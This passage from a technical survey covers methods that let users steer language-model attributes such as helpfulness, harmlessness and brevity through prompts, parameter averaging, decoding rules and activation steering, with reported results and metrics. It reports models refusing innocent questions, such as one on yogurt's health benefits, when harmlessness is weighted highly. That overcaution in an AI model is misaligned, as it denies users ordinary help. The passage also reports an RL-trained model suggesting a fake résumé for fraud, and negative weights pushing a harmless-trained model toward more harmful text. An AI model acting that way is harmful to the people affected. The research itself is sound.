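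loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and both policies see the prompt and the weights. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to write the winner and less likely to write the loser, relative to the starting model.

For example, response B can have a higher weighted score than response A when helpfulness has weight 0.6, but a lower one when the weight is 0.8. The same pair then trains the model to favor B or A depending on the weights in the prompt. But if one response scores higher on every attribute, it wins whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. The method therefore needs a starting model whose responses already differ in which attributes they do well on. The loss also ignores the difference between the two scores, so a narrow win produces the same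 label as a clear one.

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on dialogue (helpfulness and harmlessness) and on summarization (summary quality and factual consistency). They evaluated each model at 11 weight pairs. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of Rewards-in-Context, of reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt, and of a method that averages the parameters of separately trained models. A variant of the averaging method scored higher on single attributes but had worse trade-offs between attributes. They also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses at the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% above those of the alternatives.

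In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help using a fake identity to get a job at a bank. When both models are given the same weights, with 0.8 on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO model advises against the plan and lists the risks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning suggests making a fake résumé. With 0.8 on harmlessness, both decline. Whether a user should be able to lower harmlessness at all is a question for later.

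When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B, the outputs at different weights remained similar, even after four passes through the training data. They trained only small add-on matrices, while Gupta and colleagues had trained all the parameters of another model for longer. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their own setup, but the result suggests that the method depends a good deal on the starting model.

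### Weights in the parameters

The weights can also change the network directly. Panacea and Conditional Language Policy, both from 2024, do this in different ways. Panacea builds on LoRA, a technique that leaves a network's large parameter matrices alone and trains a small matrix to add to each. According to Lee and colleagues, Panacea breaks each added matrix into components with a multiplier each, and uses the user's attribute weights as multipliers. Conditional Language Policy keeps a separate version of some or all parameters for each attribute and mixes them in proportion to the weights:

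θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ.

The method draws new weights throughout training, so it trains the mixtures as well as the versions for single attributes. Gupta and colleagues note that its developers got better steering in some cases by also putting the weights in the prompt.

A number in the prompt is only a few words among many, and it can have little effect on the model's output. Lee and colleagues suspect that this happens more with long prompts. Weights used to mix the model's parameters affect the computation even if the model handles numbers in the prompt poorly. Gupta and colleagues argue that this method has a drawback when many people use the model, because each new set of weights requires another mixture of parameters, while a weight in the prompt adds only a few words to the input.

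Two recent comparisons disagree about whether conditioning a model on the setting works better through the prompt or through the parameters. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained the same model both ways, though their setting was a risk level instead of a set of attribute weights. A risk level of 0.1 means improving the worst 10% of the model's responses, and 0.9 means improving the worst 90%. Conditioning through the parameters worked better on all three tasks. Conditioning the attention layers added about 1% to the parameters and took no longer to train than the prompt version.

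Lee and colleagues found the opposite. Their prompt-based model reached a hypervolume of 10.6 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 7.7 for Panacea. But they had to rebuild Panacea themselves, and the two methods sampled their training weights differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Model size may explain the disagreement. Liu, Wu and colleagues used a model with 70 million parameters, which may be too small to make good use of a number in its prompt, while Lee and colleagues used one with 7 billion.

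### Which weights to practice on

A poor choice of p(w), the distribution of weights in the training objective, can ruin the result. Developers usually draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration parameter α. At α = 1, all weight vectors are equally likely. Lowering α below 1 tends to concentrate the weight on fewer attributes, and raising it above 1 tends to make the weights more equal.

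Gupta and colleagues varied α, the MO-ODPO parameter that controls how widely the attribute weights vary during training. A low α makes most of the weights extreme. On dialogue, this produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not anything in between, probably because it was rarely trained to balance the two. A high α makes the weights similar to one another. On summarization, this produced nearly the same kind of summary at every setting, probably because ignoring the weights had little effect on the training loss. The best values were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarization.

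In October 2026 Lee and colleagues proposed MAESTRO, a method that adjusts the weights used in training as the model learns. Ordinary training improves the average score over all settings, which can hide poor results on a few of them. Suppose a change raises the score by 0.1 on 90% of the sampled weights and lowers it by 0.1 on the other 10%, where it is hard to score well. The average still rises by 0.08, so ordinary training would keep the change. MAESTRO instead shifts the Dirichlet distribution toward the weights at which the current model scores worst. It updates the distribution using a small batch of responses, trains the model on weights from the new distribution, and repeats.

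An experiment on the HH-RLHF dataset compared MAESTRO's adaptive distribution with fixed α values of 0.5, 1 and 5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, α = 5 covered about as wide a range as MAESTRO, with somewhat worse trade-offs. For humor and helpfulness, α = 5 was the worst of the three fixed values, and none of them covered the range that MAESTRO did. An adaptive distribution therefore seems most useful when the developer doesn't know in advance which weights are hard. However, low scores are an imperfect way to identify those weights, since some may score low because no response could do better, and more training on them would be wasted.

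On another dataset, BeaverTails, the gain was clearest in the lowest weighted score across the 11 weight pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness, which was 0.76 for MAESTRO and 0.41 for the best alternative. On summarization, MAESTRO's hypervolume was almost the same as the runner-up's, because the two scorers in that task barely conflict and there was little to trade off.

Lee and colleagues included a description of each attribute in the prompt, along with the percentages. Leaving out the descriptions narrowed the range of outcomes. The humor description includes an instruction to be brief and casual, because the humor scorer gives short replies higher scores. A user who raises humor is therefore also asking for shorter answers.

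### Penalizing a missed setting

*One Model for All* adds a second goal to the weighted sum. Its method, Multi-Objective Control, penalizes the model when its average scores differ from the weight vector itself:

penalty = max( 0, mean squared difference between average scores and weights − 0.1 ).

With two attributes, the penalty is zero if each average score is within about 0.3 of its weight. At each step, a formula balances the penalty against the weighted sum so that the update improves both where possible.

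The penalty also treats each weight as a target score, so the scale of the scores matters more than usual. The method rescales each score by subtracting a running average, dividing by twice the standard deviation and adding 1. An average response therefore scores 1, and a weight of 0.5 sets a target one standard deviation below average, which the user can't tell from the weight. The weighted sum still rewards higher scores.

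Even so, the penalty helped considerably. The team measured how well the order of the outputs matched the order of the weights, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the full method put one of the 55 pairs formed by 11 weight vectors in the wrong order (tau 0.96). Without the penalty, 12 pairs were in the wrong order (tau 0.56), and the hypervolume fell from 10.9 to 6.3. With the penalty alone, the order was close to random and the hypervolume was 1.9.

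On Llama-2-7B, the full method ordered every pair correctly for humor against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context had a tau of 0.78 with humor and 0.91 with harmlessness. The scores came from the reward models used in training, and no people judged the outputs. Lee and colleagues did not include Multi-Objective Control in their comparison, and their attempt at MO-ODPO failed, so there is no fair test of the three recent methods against each other.

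### Training cost

Lee and colleagues measured the computing resources used by several methods on one task with two attributes, using the same base model and type of GPU for each method.

| Method | How the user's setting enters | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each of 11 weight pairs | User gets the matching model | 101.9 |
| Panacea | Weights in the parameters | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target levels in the prompt | 20.1 |
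| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | 9.0 |

Each of the 11 separate models took about 9.3 hours to train, and MAESTRO trained one model for all the settings in roughly the time of a single ordinary run. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea took longer because they needed additional stages or epochs. Yang and colleagues had reported that Rewards-in-Context used about a tenth of the compute needed for separate models, not a fifth. These ratios depend on how many separate models the comparison includes, so a finer grid of weights would make every shared model look more efficient. Multi-Objective Control is also practical for small groups, since its developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

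### Adding an attribute

None of these methods lets a developer simply add another slider. For SteerLM, people must rate responses on the new attribute, and the developer then retrains the predictor, relabels the data and repeats the fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues point out that the rating takes fairly little work. Each response needs one rating, while comparing every pair among four to nine responses takes 6 to 36 judgments per prompt.

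Adding an attribute to Rewards-in-Context or the weight-conditioned methods requires a new reward model and another round of training. Panacea and Conditional Language Policy also need additional parameters. None of these methods needs human ratings of every attribute on the same responses. As Gupta and colleagues note, this is useful because preference datasets for different attributes usually contain different responses. *Controllable Preference Optimization* does require scores on all attributes for each response.

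Adding an attribute can make the existing ones harder to control. *One Model for All* tested harmlessness, helpfulness and humor together at 11 weight vectors. Tau, now measured separately for each attribute, was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humor and 0.51 for helpfulness, compared with an average of 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. Even with the better method, therefore, raising the weight on helpfulness often failed to raise the helpfulness score. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, because with three attributes the best score on one also depends on how the user divides the remaining weight between the other two.

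One possible advantage of putting weights in the prompt is that a developer can change the attribute names without changing the model. Lee and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then asked it to balance humor and helpfulness. With the same prompts, its outputs covered four to five times the range of the starting model's. The model had apparently learned something general about following percentages. But only humor was new, and the starting model had hardly responded to the percentages.

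### Combinations absent from the training data

SteerLM's bootstrapping round uses only combinations of labels that already occur in the data, so it doesn't train the model on new ones. Rewards-in-Context generates examples where several scores are high, which are rare in the data. This should make the model more reliable on unusual requests.

Weight-conditioned models mostly need to interpolate between the settings they were trained on. Multi-Objective Control was trained on weights in steps of 0.1, including both extremes, so any new pair of weights lies between two pairs used in training. On four random sets of new weights, its outputs were in the right order every time (tau 1.00), while tau for Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. Liu, Wu and colleagues found something similar for risk levels when they trained a model at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in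 between. On a safety task, this single model scored 8.54 at level 0.2, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that level.

Changing the scorer is a harder test than changing the weights. When Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO kept its lead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. Rewards-in-Context uses scores on particular reward models as its targets, so it may have learned the quirks of those models more than the attributes they were meant to measure. Weight-conditioned models can learn such quirks too. On HH-RLHF, the models trained with every method refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. The original harmlessness scorer rewarded these refusals, and the new one penalized them.

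## How can settings be applied after training?

A developer can also train models without any user's weights and apply the weights only when the models generate answers. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper, argues for this because retraining a large model for every set of preferences is too expensive. The weights can adjust a model's parameters or its next-token predictions, or they can act through a small model that guides a large one. Sliders can also change a model's internal activations directly, but they then set steering strengths instead of weights.

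### Averaging parameters

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one model per attribute, all from the same starting model. They then averaged the models' parameters using the user's weights, θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ. Conditional Language Policy averages parameters in the same way, but it also trains the mixtures. When a user moves helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.8, the program computes a new average and loads it. Each answer then takes as much compute as one from an ordinary model.

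Averaging parameters is not guaranteed to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it fails. An attention layer multiplies two parameter matrices together, so flipping the sign of both leaves the layer's output unchanged. But averaging the original matrices with the flipped ones gives zero, and the layer stops working.

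A shared starting point makes such accidents unlikely, because fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short way and the models stay close together. Rame and colleagues prove that some average is optimal in a simplified case. Suppose each attribute's score falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ × ‖θ − θᵢ‖²,

where ηᵢ sets how fast the score falls. The parameters that maximize the weighted sum are then

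θ = (w₁η₁θ₁ + … + wₖηₖθₖ) / (w₁η₁ + … + wₖηₖ).

This is an average of the trained models, but its coefficients match the user's weights only if all the η are equal. Suppose a user puts 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on brevity, and helpfulness falls three times as fast as brevity. The right coefficient for the helpfulness model is then 1.8/2.2, or about 0.82, so using 0.6 gives this user too little helpfulness. In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that using the user's weights directly as coefficients came close to the best result, but the test used only two related metrics.

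Their text experiments used LLaMA-7B. On two summarization tasks, they compared the averaged models with models trained separately at different weights, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The averaged models scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while the separately trained models scored 0.340 and 1.186. Averaging therefore did about as well with two training runs instead of many. Doubling the length of training did not hurt the results. Averaging did worse when the rewards strongly conflicted, probably because such rewards move the models' parameters further apart.

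In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested averaging models whose settings were closer together. They trained separate 7-billion-parameter models at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, with the rest of the weight on harmlessness. They then averaged neighboring models to reach the weights in between and compared each average with a model trained directly at that weight.

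| How the program reaches the new weight | Mean gap in helpfulness score | Mean gap in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two nearest models | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Use the nearest model, from a set spaced 0.2 apart | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Use the nearest model, from a set spaced 0.5 apart | 2.01 | 2.79 |

Averaging was better overall, but at a weight of 0.9 its helpfulness was far from that of the directly trained model. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. Even so, a user who needs an exact trade-off can't rely on averaging two models with similar weights, and Rewarded Soups averages models from opposite ends of the scale.

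### Multiplying predictions

Shi and colleagues' Multi-Objective Decoding also starts with one model per attribute but leaves their parameters unchanged. It runs all the models at once and combines their probabilities for each next token.

The rule for combining them follows from the known form of the best policy under the training penalty. For attribute i alone, with starting model π₀ and penalty β, that form is πᵢ ∝ π₀ × exp(rᵢ/β), and solving it for the reward gives

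rᵢ(x, y) = β log( πᵢ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt.

The trained model therefore contains its reward, and nobody needs the original reward model to recover it. With the weighted sum of these rewards in place of the single reward, the same form becomes

π_w ∝ π₀ × (π₁/π₀)^w₁ × … × (πₖ/π₀)^wₖ.

Since the weights add up to 1, the powers of π₀ cancel, and what remains is

π_w ∝ π₁^w₁ × … × πₖ^wₖ.

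Suppose an answer about the wine stain has reached "use a mild detergent". The next token is either a period, which ends the answer, or "but", which leads to the advice to test the detergent first. The helpfulness model gives "but" a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The brevity model gives it 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. With weight w on helpfulness, the combined odds are

9^w × 0.25^(1 − w).

At w = 0.5 the odds are 1.5, so "but" has a probability of 60%. The probability is 34% at w = 0.2 and 81% at w = 0.8. Shi and colleagues' program always picks the most likely token, so the warning appears when w is above 0.39.

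Multiplying also lets each model nearly rule out a word on its own. If the brevity model gave "but" a probability of only 0.1%, multiplying at equal weights would give the word about 9%, while averaging the two probabilities would give it 45%.

The derivation assumes that all the models were trained with the same β. If the helpfulness model had half the β of the brevity model, equal weights would count its reward twice as much. The result holds for whole responses, but the program applies it one token at a time. A first word can be likely under both models even though they would continue it in incompatible ways, and the token-by-token rule can't detect this in advance. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation.

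In tests with three Llama-2-7B models, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, the method achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging when the attributes were weighted equally. Models trained separately for each set of weights still did better at balancing harmlessness and humor.

The models can differ in size and architecture as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a programming test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With equal weights it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone. Users can't tell from the weights alone when a mixture will do worse than every model in it.

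Weights can be negative if they add up to 1. With a weight of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −12.0. With weights of 5 and −4, it fell to −14.9. A model trained to be harmless can thus help produce harmful text. Parameter averaging failed at weights of 5 and −4, producing a model that repeated the word "Start".

### Adding a model of what to avoid

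Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, add a policy trained to produce failures. Their method, PRISM, has one positive policy per reward and a single negative policy, which learns to write responses that score badly on any of the rewards. The program adds the positive policies' log-probabilities for the next token and subtracts the negative policy's:

log π(t) = a₁ log π₁(t) + … + aₖ log πₖ(t) − g log π₋(t) + constant,

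with a₁ + … + aₖ − g = 1. The sliders no longer have to add up to 1, because raising all of them also raises g, which pushes the text harder away from failures. In the detergent example, both sliders might stand at 1, so that g is also 1. Suppose stopping without the warning is a common failure, and the negative policy gives "but" odds of only 1 to 2. The combined odds are 9 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 4.5, and "but" has a probability of 82%, up from 60% without the negative policy.

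All the policies share one language model, but each has its own prefix, a short series of learned vectors added to the input. Each positive policy learns from its own reward, so conflicting rewards don't have to be combined into one training signal. Training on failures changes only the negative prefix, so the shared model doesn't learn to write bad answers.

Liang and colleagues tested three small models on science questions, with one reward for correct answers and one for the required format. PRISM's overall scores were 17.8, 2.6 and 0.6 points higher than the best alternative's. (The paper reports 8.0 for the second model, but one of its averages doesn't match the three scores behind it.) Much of the largest gain came from format. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of the first model's answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with at most 28% with the other methods. Accuracy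 was 33%, compared with 31%. These scores measure answer quality at the chosen weights, not how well the sliders control the answers.

### Guiding a frozen model

Fine-tuning a separate copy of a large model for each attribute takes a lot of compute. Freezing the large model and training a small one to adjust its predictions takes less. An ordinary reward model doesn't adjust predictions well because it scores complete responses. Its scores for partial responses are inaccurate, and completing a response for every candidate token would take too long.

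GenARM, a method from 2025, solves this with an autoregressive reward model, which is a small language model trained on preference pairs. The log-probability that it gives a token serves as that token's reward. With one such guide per attribute, the next-token rule is

π(t) ∝ π_base(t) × g₁(t)^(w₁/β) × … × gₖ(t)^(wₖ/β),

where π_base is the frozen model, gᵢ is the guide for attribute i, and β sets how strongly the guides pull. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, see two problems with this. Every guide has to run for every token, and the guides learn separately, so their signals can clash when the program combines them.

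PARM replaces them with one guide that takes the weights as input:

π(t) ∝ π_base(t) × g_w(t)^(1/β).

The weights change a small matrix inside the guide's LoRA parameters, so moving the slider changes the guide while the large model stays frozen. Suppose the large model gives "but" odds of 1.5, and the guide gives it odds of 0.5 when helpfulness has weight 0.2 and 4 when it has weight 0.8. With β = 1, moving the slider from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the probability of "but" from 43% to 86%. With β = 2, the same move raises it only from 51% to 75%. As in training, the developer's choice of β limits how much the user can change.

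Lin and colleagues used a guide with 7 billion parameters to steer a frozen model with 65 billion. Groups that cannot afford to fine-tune the larger model can therefore still use adjustable weights.

PARM's guide still has a separate set of parameters for each attribute. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that the features these parameters learn can become entangled. UniARM instead applies the user's weights to average numerical representations of the attributes' written descriptions, then uses the average to scale and shift features that all attributes share. The number of parameters no longer grows with the number of attributes.

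On a safety task, UniARM's hypervolume was 18.5% higher than PARM's, and its average weighted score at the requested weights was 30.2% higher. When small guides steered larger models, the gains in hypervolume and weighted score were 9.1% and 6.8% on that task, and 5.4% and 10.7% on an assistant task. The weighted-score percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the scorer's scale.

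Other methods guide the frozen model with value models, which estimate how well a response will score if it continues from a given token. *MAVIS* trains a small value model for each attribute and combines their estimates using the user's weights. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges the value models into one that scores all candidate tokens in a single pass, whereas earlier value models needed a separate run for each.

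### Rewards that are not weighted sums

All the rules so far treat a user's preferences as a weighted sum of attribute scores. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) allows any formula that turns those scores into a single number. A user could then ask for warmth near a certain level and still trade it against brevity.

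The method needs a model that can write to given attribute levels, as SteerLM does. The program samples a set of attribute descriptions, such as "helpfulness 0.9, brevity 0.2", and calculates the user's reward for each. It then compares the model's predictions with and without each description:

log π_new(t) = log π(t) + γ × average over y of r̂(y) × [ log π(t | y) − log π(t) ] + constant.

Here y is a description, and r̂(y) is its reward, standardized within the sampled set. The bracketed term is positive for tokens that the description makes more likely. Descriptions with high rewards therefore make the tokens they favor more likely, and descriptions with low rewards make theirs less likely. The number γ sets the overall strength of this effect.

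Sample size affects how finely a slider controls the output. If the sample contains only the scores of responses A and B from the earlier example, standardization always gives the better one +1 and the other −1. The output would then stay the same at every helpfulness weight below 2/3 and flip at 2/3. A larger sample gives smoother control, but each description requires another pass through the model for every token.

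Peysakhovich and Berman tested the method on molecules, not on assistants. They trained a model with 600 million parameters to write chemical formulas with given properties, then tried the method with 24 reward functions, each using up to four of 25 properties. One function rewarded a molecular weight near 400, a polar surface area near 90 and few hydrogen bond donors. The method raised rewards about as much as a fairly long run of reinforcement learning, and it didn't make the molecules less varied.

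Requesting the ideal property levels directly worked better on average, but for four of the 24 functions it did worse than guidance or reinforcement learning because the ideal combination was rare in the training data. Guidance is therefore most useful when users know how they would trade attributes against each other but not which combinations are achievable.

### Weights that change during the answer

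MATO, a method that Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MATO*, needs neither a reward model nor any training. The user describes each preference in words, for example "use concise language", and the program runs the same model with and without that description. The difference serves as a reward for each token:

Rₖ(t) = β × log( π(t | prompt, description k) / π(t | prompt) ).

The program adds up these rewards over the text written so far and recalculates the weights before each new token:

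wₖ(now) ∝ wₖ(user) × exp( −Rₖ(so far) / τ ).

The program lowers the weight of a preference that the answer has served well and raises the weight of one it has neglected. Suppose a user sets expertise to 0.8 and accessibility to 0.2, and after a few sentences the two preferences have accumulated rewards of 2 and 1. With τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. The user's numbers are therefore only a starting point. This helps prevent neglect, but a user who wants expertise to dominate may get less of it than they asked for.

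The program then raises the prediction made under each description to the power of that description's current weight. It multiplies these predictions together, along with the prediction from a prompt that lists all the preferences. Finally, it takes 80 small optimization steps per token to strengthen the result.

Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions with four preferences each, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on every preference. With Qwen3-8B, the average rating was 3.66 when the prompt left out the preferences, 4.19 when it listed them and 4.30 with MATO. Most of the improvement came from telling the model what the user wanted. MATO raised the score on each answer's lowest-rated preference somewhat more than the average, from 3.23 with the simple list to 3.42. On a smaller model, turning off MATO's changing weights lowered the average only from 2.99 to 2.88.

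The four preferences in this test had equal weights, so it provides little evidence about unequal ones. In a separate test, the researchers varied the balance between humor and helpfulness in steps of 0.2. Writing the weights in a prompt produced unevenly spaced outcomes, and MATO spaced them more evenly. Trained methods, including Rewards-in-Context and prediction mixing, produced the smoothest range of outcomes but generally scored lower.

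### Adding directions to activations

Activation steering needs a direction to add to the model's activations. A common way to find one is to collect texts that show an attribute and texts that show its opposite, run the model on both, and record the activations at one layer. The direction is the average for the first group minus the average for the second. The program then applies it at the same layer while the model writes:

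h′ = h + strength × direction.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) applies this principle in a writing tool. When a user types a new attribute, one language model writes two contrasting descriptions of it for the current prompt. Qwen3.5-4B, the model that writes the draft, then runs under each description, and the program subtracts one set of average activations at layer 21 from the other.

DimSteer can also find directions without a specified attribute. It generates 30 versions of a text and applies principal component analysis to their activations to find the directions along which they differ most. It keeps up to three of these directions. A second language model compares texts from the two ends of each direction and names the slider for each direction, for example "Formality" or "Urgency".

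With several sliders, the update is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (s₁v₁ + … + sₖvₖ),

where each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, each sᵢ is a slider's value between −1.5 and 1.5, and ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation vector. A slider at 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as the activation itself. Mallavarapu and Gu chose layer 21 after a pilot in which layers 18 to 24 changed the text visibly and kept it fluent.

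The sliders are independent only if their directions are at right angles. If the cosine of the angle between the warmth and enthusiasm directions is 0.6, setting warmth to 0.5 also moves the activations 0.3 along the enthusiasm direction. Setting enthusiasm to −0.3 would cancel this, but it would also reduce the movement along the warmth direction from 0.5 to 0.32.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier steering methods don't scale to several conflicting attributes, such as more helpfulness and less toxicity. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes the activations only at selected tokens. The formula sets no limit on how strongly a direction can be applied, so the point at which the text degrades has to be found by experiment.

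### Cost, access and number of attributes

The methods differ in how much work they do before and during an answer. In the table, k is the number of attributes.

| Method | Training needed | Model runs per token | Access needed to apply a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | k fine-tuned models | 1 | All parameters |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | k fine-tuned models | k | Next-token probabilities |
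| PRISM | 1 model with k + 1 prefixes | k + 1, in one batch | Next-token probabilities and the learned prefixes |
| PARM and UniARM | 1 small guide | 1 large and 1 small | Next-token probabilities |
| Reward-weighted guidance | 1 attribute-conditioned model | 1, plus 1 per sampled description | Next-token probabilities |
| MATO | None | k + 2 | Next-token probabilities |
| Activation steering | None, but one direction per slider | 1 | Internal activations |

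Luo and colleagues measured training and generation times on the task with humor and helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context took 3.4 hours to train and 0.05 seconds to generate each token. Multi-Objective Decoding took 131 hours and 0.12 seconds, while MATO needed no training and took 0.16 seconds per token. At these speeds, a 300-token answer takes 15, 36 and 48 seconds, respectively. Running MATO's copies of the model in parallel cut its time to 0.12 to 0.15 seconds per token, though the copies still use computing power.

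Adding a vector to the activations takes almost no time, but the program has to generate the text again after every change. In DimSteer, a new draft after a slider change took 14.9 seconds on average on a single older GPU. First drafts took between 5.6 and 18.5 seconds, depending on the prompt, so moving a slider takes about as long as asking again.

Rewarded Soups uses the least compute per token for a single user, but a service with many users would need a different averaged model for each one. Methods that combine the models' predictions can serve every user with the same set of models.

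Few of the experiments involved many attributes. Rame and colleagues averaged up to four models for text and five for image captions, and Shi and colleagues combined three. Luo and colleagues tested two to ten preferences. Scores generally fell as the number of preferences grew, although MATO stayed ahead of the other prompt-based methods. MATO and activation steering make it easiest to add an attribute, because the user only has to describe it. DimSteer took about 19 seconds to create a slider from a description.

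Every method in the table requires access to more than the finished text. Someone who runs an open-weight model can use any of them, but most people use a chatbot through a company's app, where only the company can apply the attribute weights.

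## Does the output change as the setting says it should?

Whichever method applies the setting, moving a brevity slider up one step should shorten the answers by about as much as one step represents and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Attribute weights relax the last requirement, because a user who gives brevity more weight accepts some loss of helpfulness in exchange. But that user hasn't agreed to lose anything that has no slider, such as accuracy.

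### Mean inner product

Papers on adjustable weights often report hypervolume together with the average weighted score at the requested weights, which is also known as the mean inner product:

mean inner product = average over w of [ w₁r₁(w) + … + wₖrₖ(w) ],

where rᵢ(w) is the average score on attribute i when the weights are w.

Hypervolume and mean inner product can rank the same systems differently. Xie and colleagues tested several systems on a safety task at 11 pairs of weights. GenARM had a larger hypervolume than Multi-Objective Decoding (97.7 versus 88.7) but a lower mean inner product (1.78 versus 2.36).

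A system can also do well on both measures when its slider does nothing. Suppose one system gives answers that score 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.8 on brevity at every setting. Another has lower quality but follows the setting exactly, so a weight of w on helpfulness gives scores of w and 1 − w. With 11 evenly spaced pairs of weights and a reference point of (0, 0), the results are:

| System | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
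|---|---|---|
| Ignores the setting | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Follows the setting | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The first system does better on both measures because both depend on the quality of the answers as well as on control. Most users would be better off with it, but someone who cares only about helpfulness would get 0.8 instead of 1 and couldn't change that. The average can also hide a single bad setting. If 10 of the 11 pairs give a weighted score of 0.9 and the last gives 0.1, the mean is still 0.83.

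*One Model for All* reports Kendall's tau, which detects a slider that has no effect but measures only the order of the outcomes. If helpfulness rises from 0.10 to 0.14 over the first half of the slider and then jumps to 0.90, the order is perfect, but the user can't get any value between 0.14 and 0.90.

### A balance that no weight selects

Some of these jumps come from the weighted sum. Suppose a question has three possible answers: a full page that scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and brevity, a single line that scores (0, 1), and a short paragraph that scores (0.45, 0.45). If helpfulness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the page totals w, the line totals 1 − w, and the paragraph always totals 0.45. Either the page or the line always totals at least 0.5, so no weights select the paragraph, just as none selected response C in the earlier example.

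Offering the paragraph would even lower a system's mean inner product. A system that always returns the answer with the highest weighted sum has a mean inner product of 0.77 over the 11 pairs. If it instead returns the paragraph when the helpfulness weight is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the mean falls to 0.74. Including the paragraph does raise hypervolume, from 0.21 to 0.41 with a reference point of (−0.1, −0.1), but hypervolume would rise just as much if the paragraph went to the wrong users.

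A Chebyshev rule can select the paragraph. It starts from how far each score falls short of the best possible score, here 1, and multiplies each shortfall by its attribute's weight. The winner is the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimize max( w₁(1 − r₁), …, wₖ(1 − rₖ) ).

At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for the page, 0.5 for the line and 0.275 for the paragraph, so the paragraph wins. It wins whenever the helpfulness weight is between about 0.36 and 0.64. The rule's weakness is that only the largest weighted shortfall counts. A paragraph that scored (0.45, 0.6) would be just as helpful and briefer, yet at equal weights it would only tie with the first paragraph. Adding a small weighted sum to the rule breaks such ties.

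A system can also reach a balance by choosing at random. If it gives the page half the time and the line half the time, it scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than the paragraph on both attributes. But each answer is still extreme, so a user who asked for a balance gets either a page or a line. Researchers usually average scores over many prompts, so this system would look balanced in their plots.

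Training on a weighted sum can produce something close to this mixture. Suppose the starting model writes each of the three answers equally often, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. With equal weights, the ideal policy then writes the page 38% of the time, the line 38% and the paragraph 23%. The average scores are (0.49, 0.49), but more than three quarters of the answers are extreme. Reporting the spread of scores at each setting, along with their average, would reveal the problem.

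### Miscalibration and side effects

A more direct test is to request a specific change and measure the change the model makes. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) did this for rewriting in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They describe each text as a point in a four-dimensional goal space of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Fixed formulas compute all four, so a judge model's mistakes can't be confused with those of the model under test. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on sentence length and syllables per word, and formality depends on the mix of parts of speech. Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, based on the range found in 8,303 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot summaries.

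Each request sets new target levels for three of the four dimensions, each between 0.1 and 0.7 away from the original text's level, and the fourth should stay the same. The prompt expresses these targets in words, such as "slightly" more formal for a change below 0.2 and "much" more formal for one above 0.5.

Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read by 0.4 and no more formal than before. The model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.3. Chang and colleagues calculate three numbers from such a result:

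- The steering error is the distance between the requested point and the actual one, here √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
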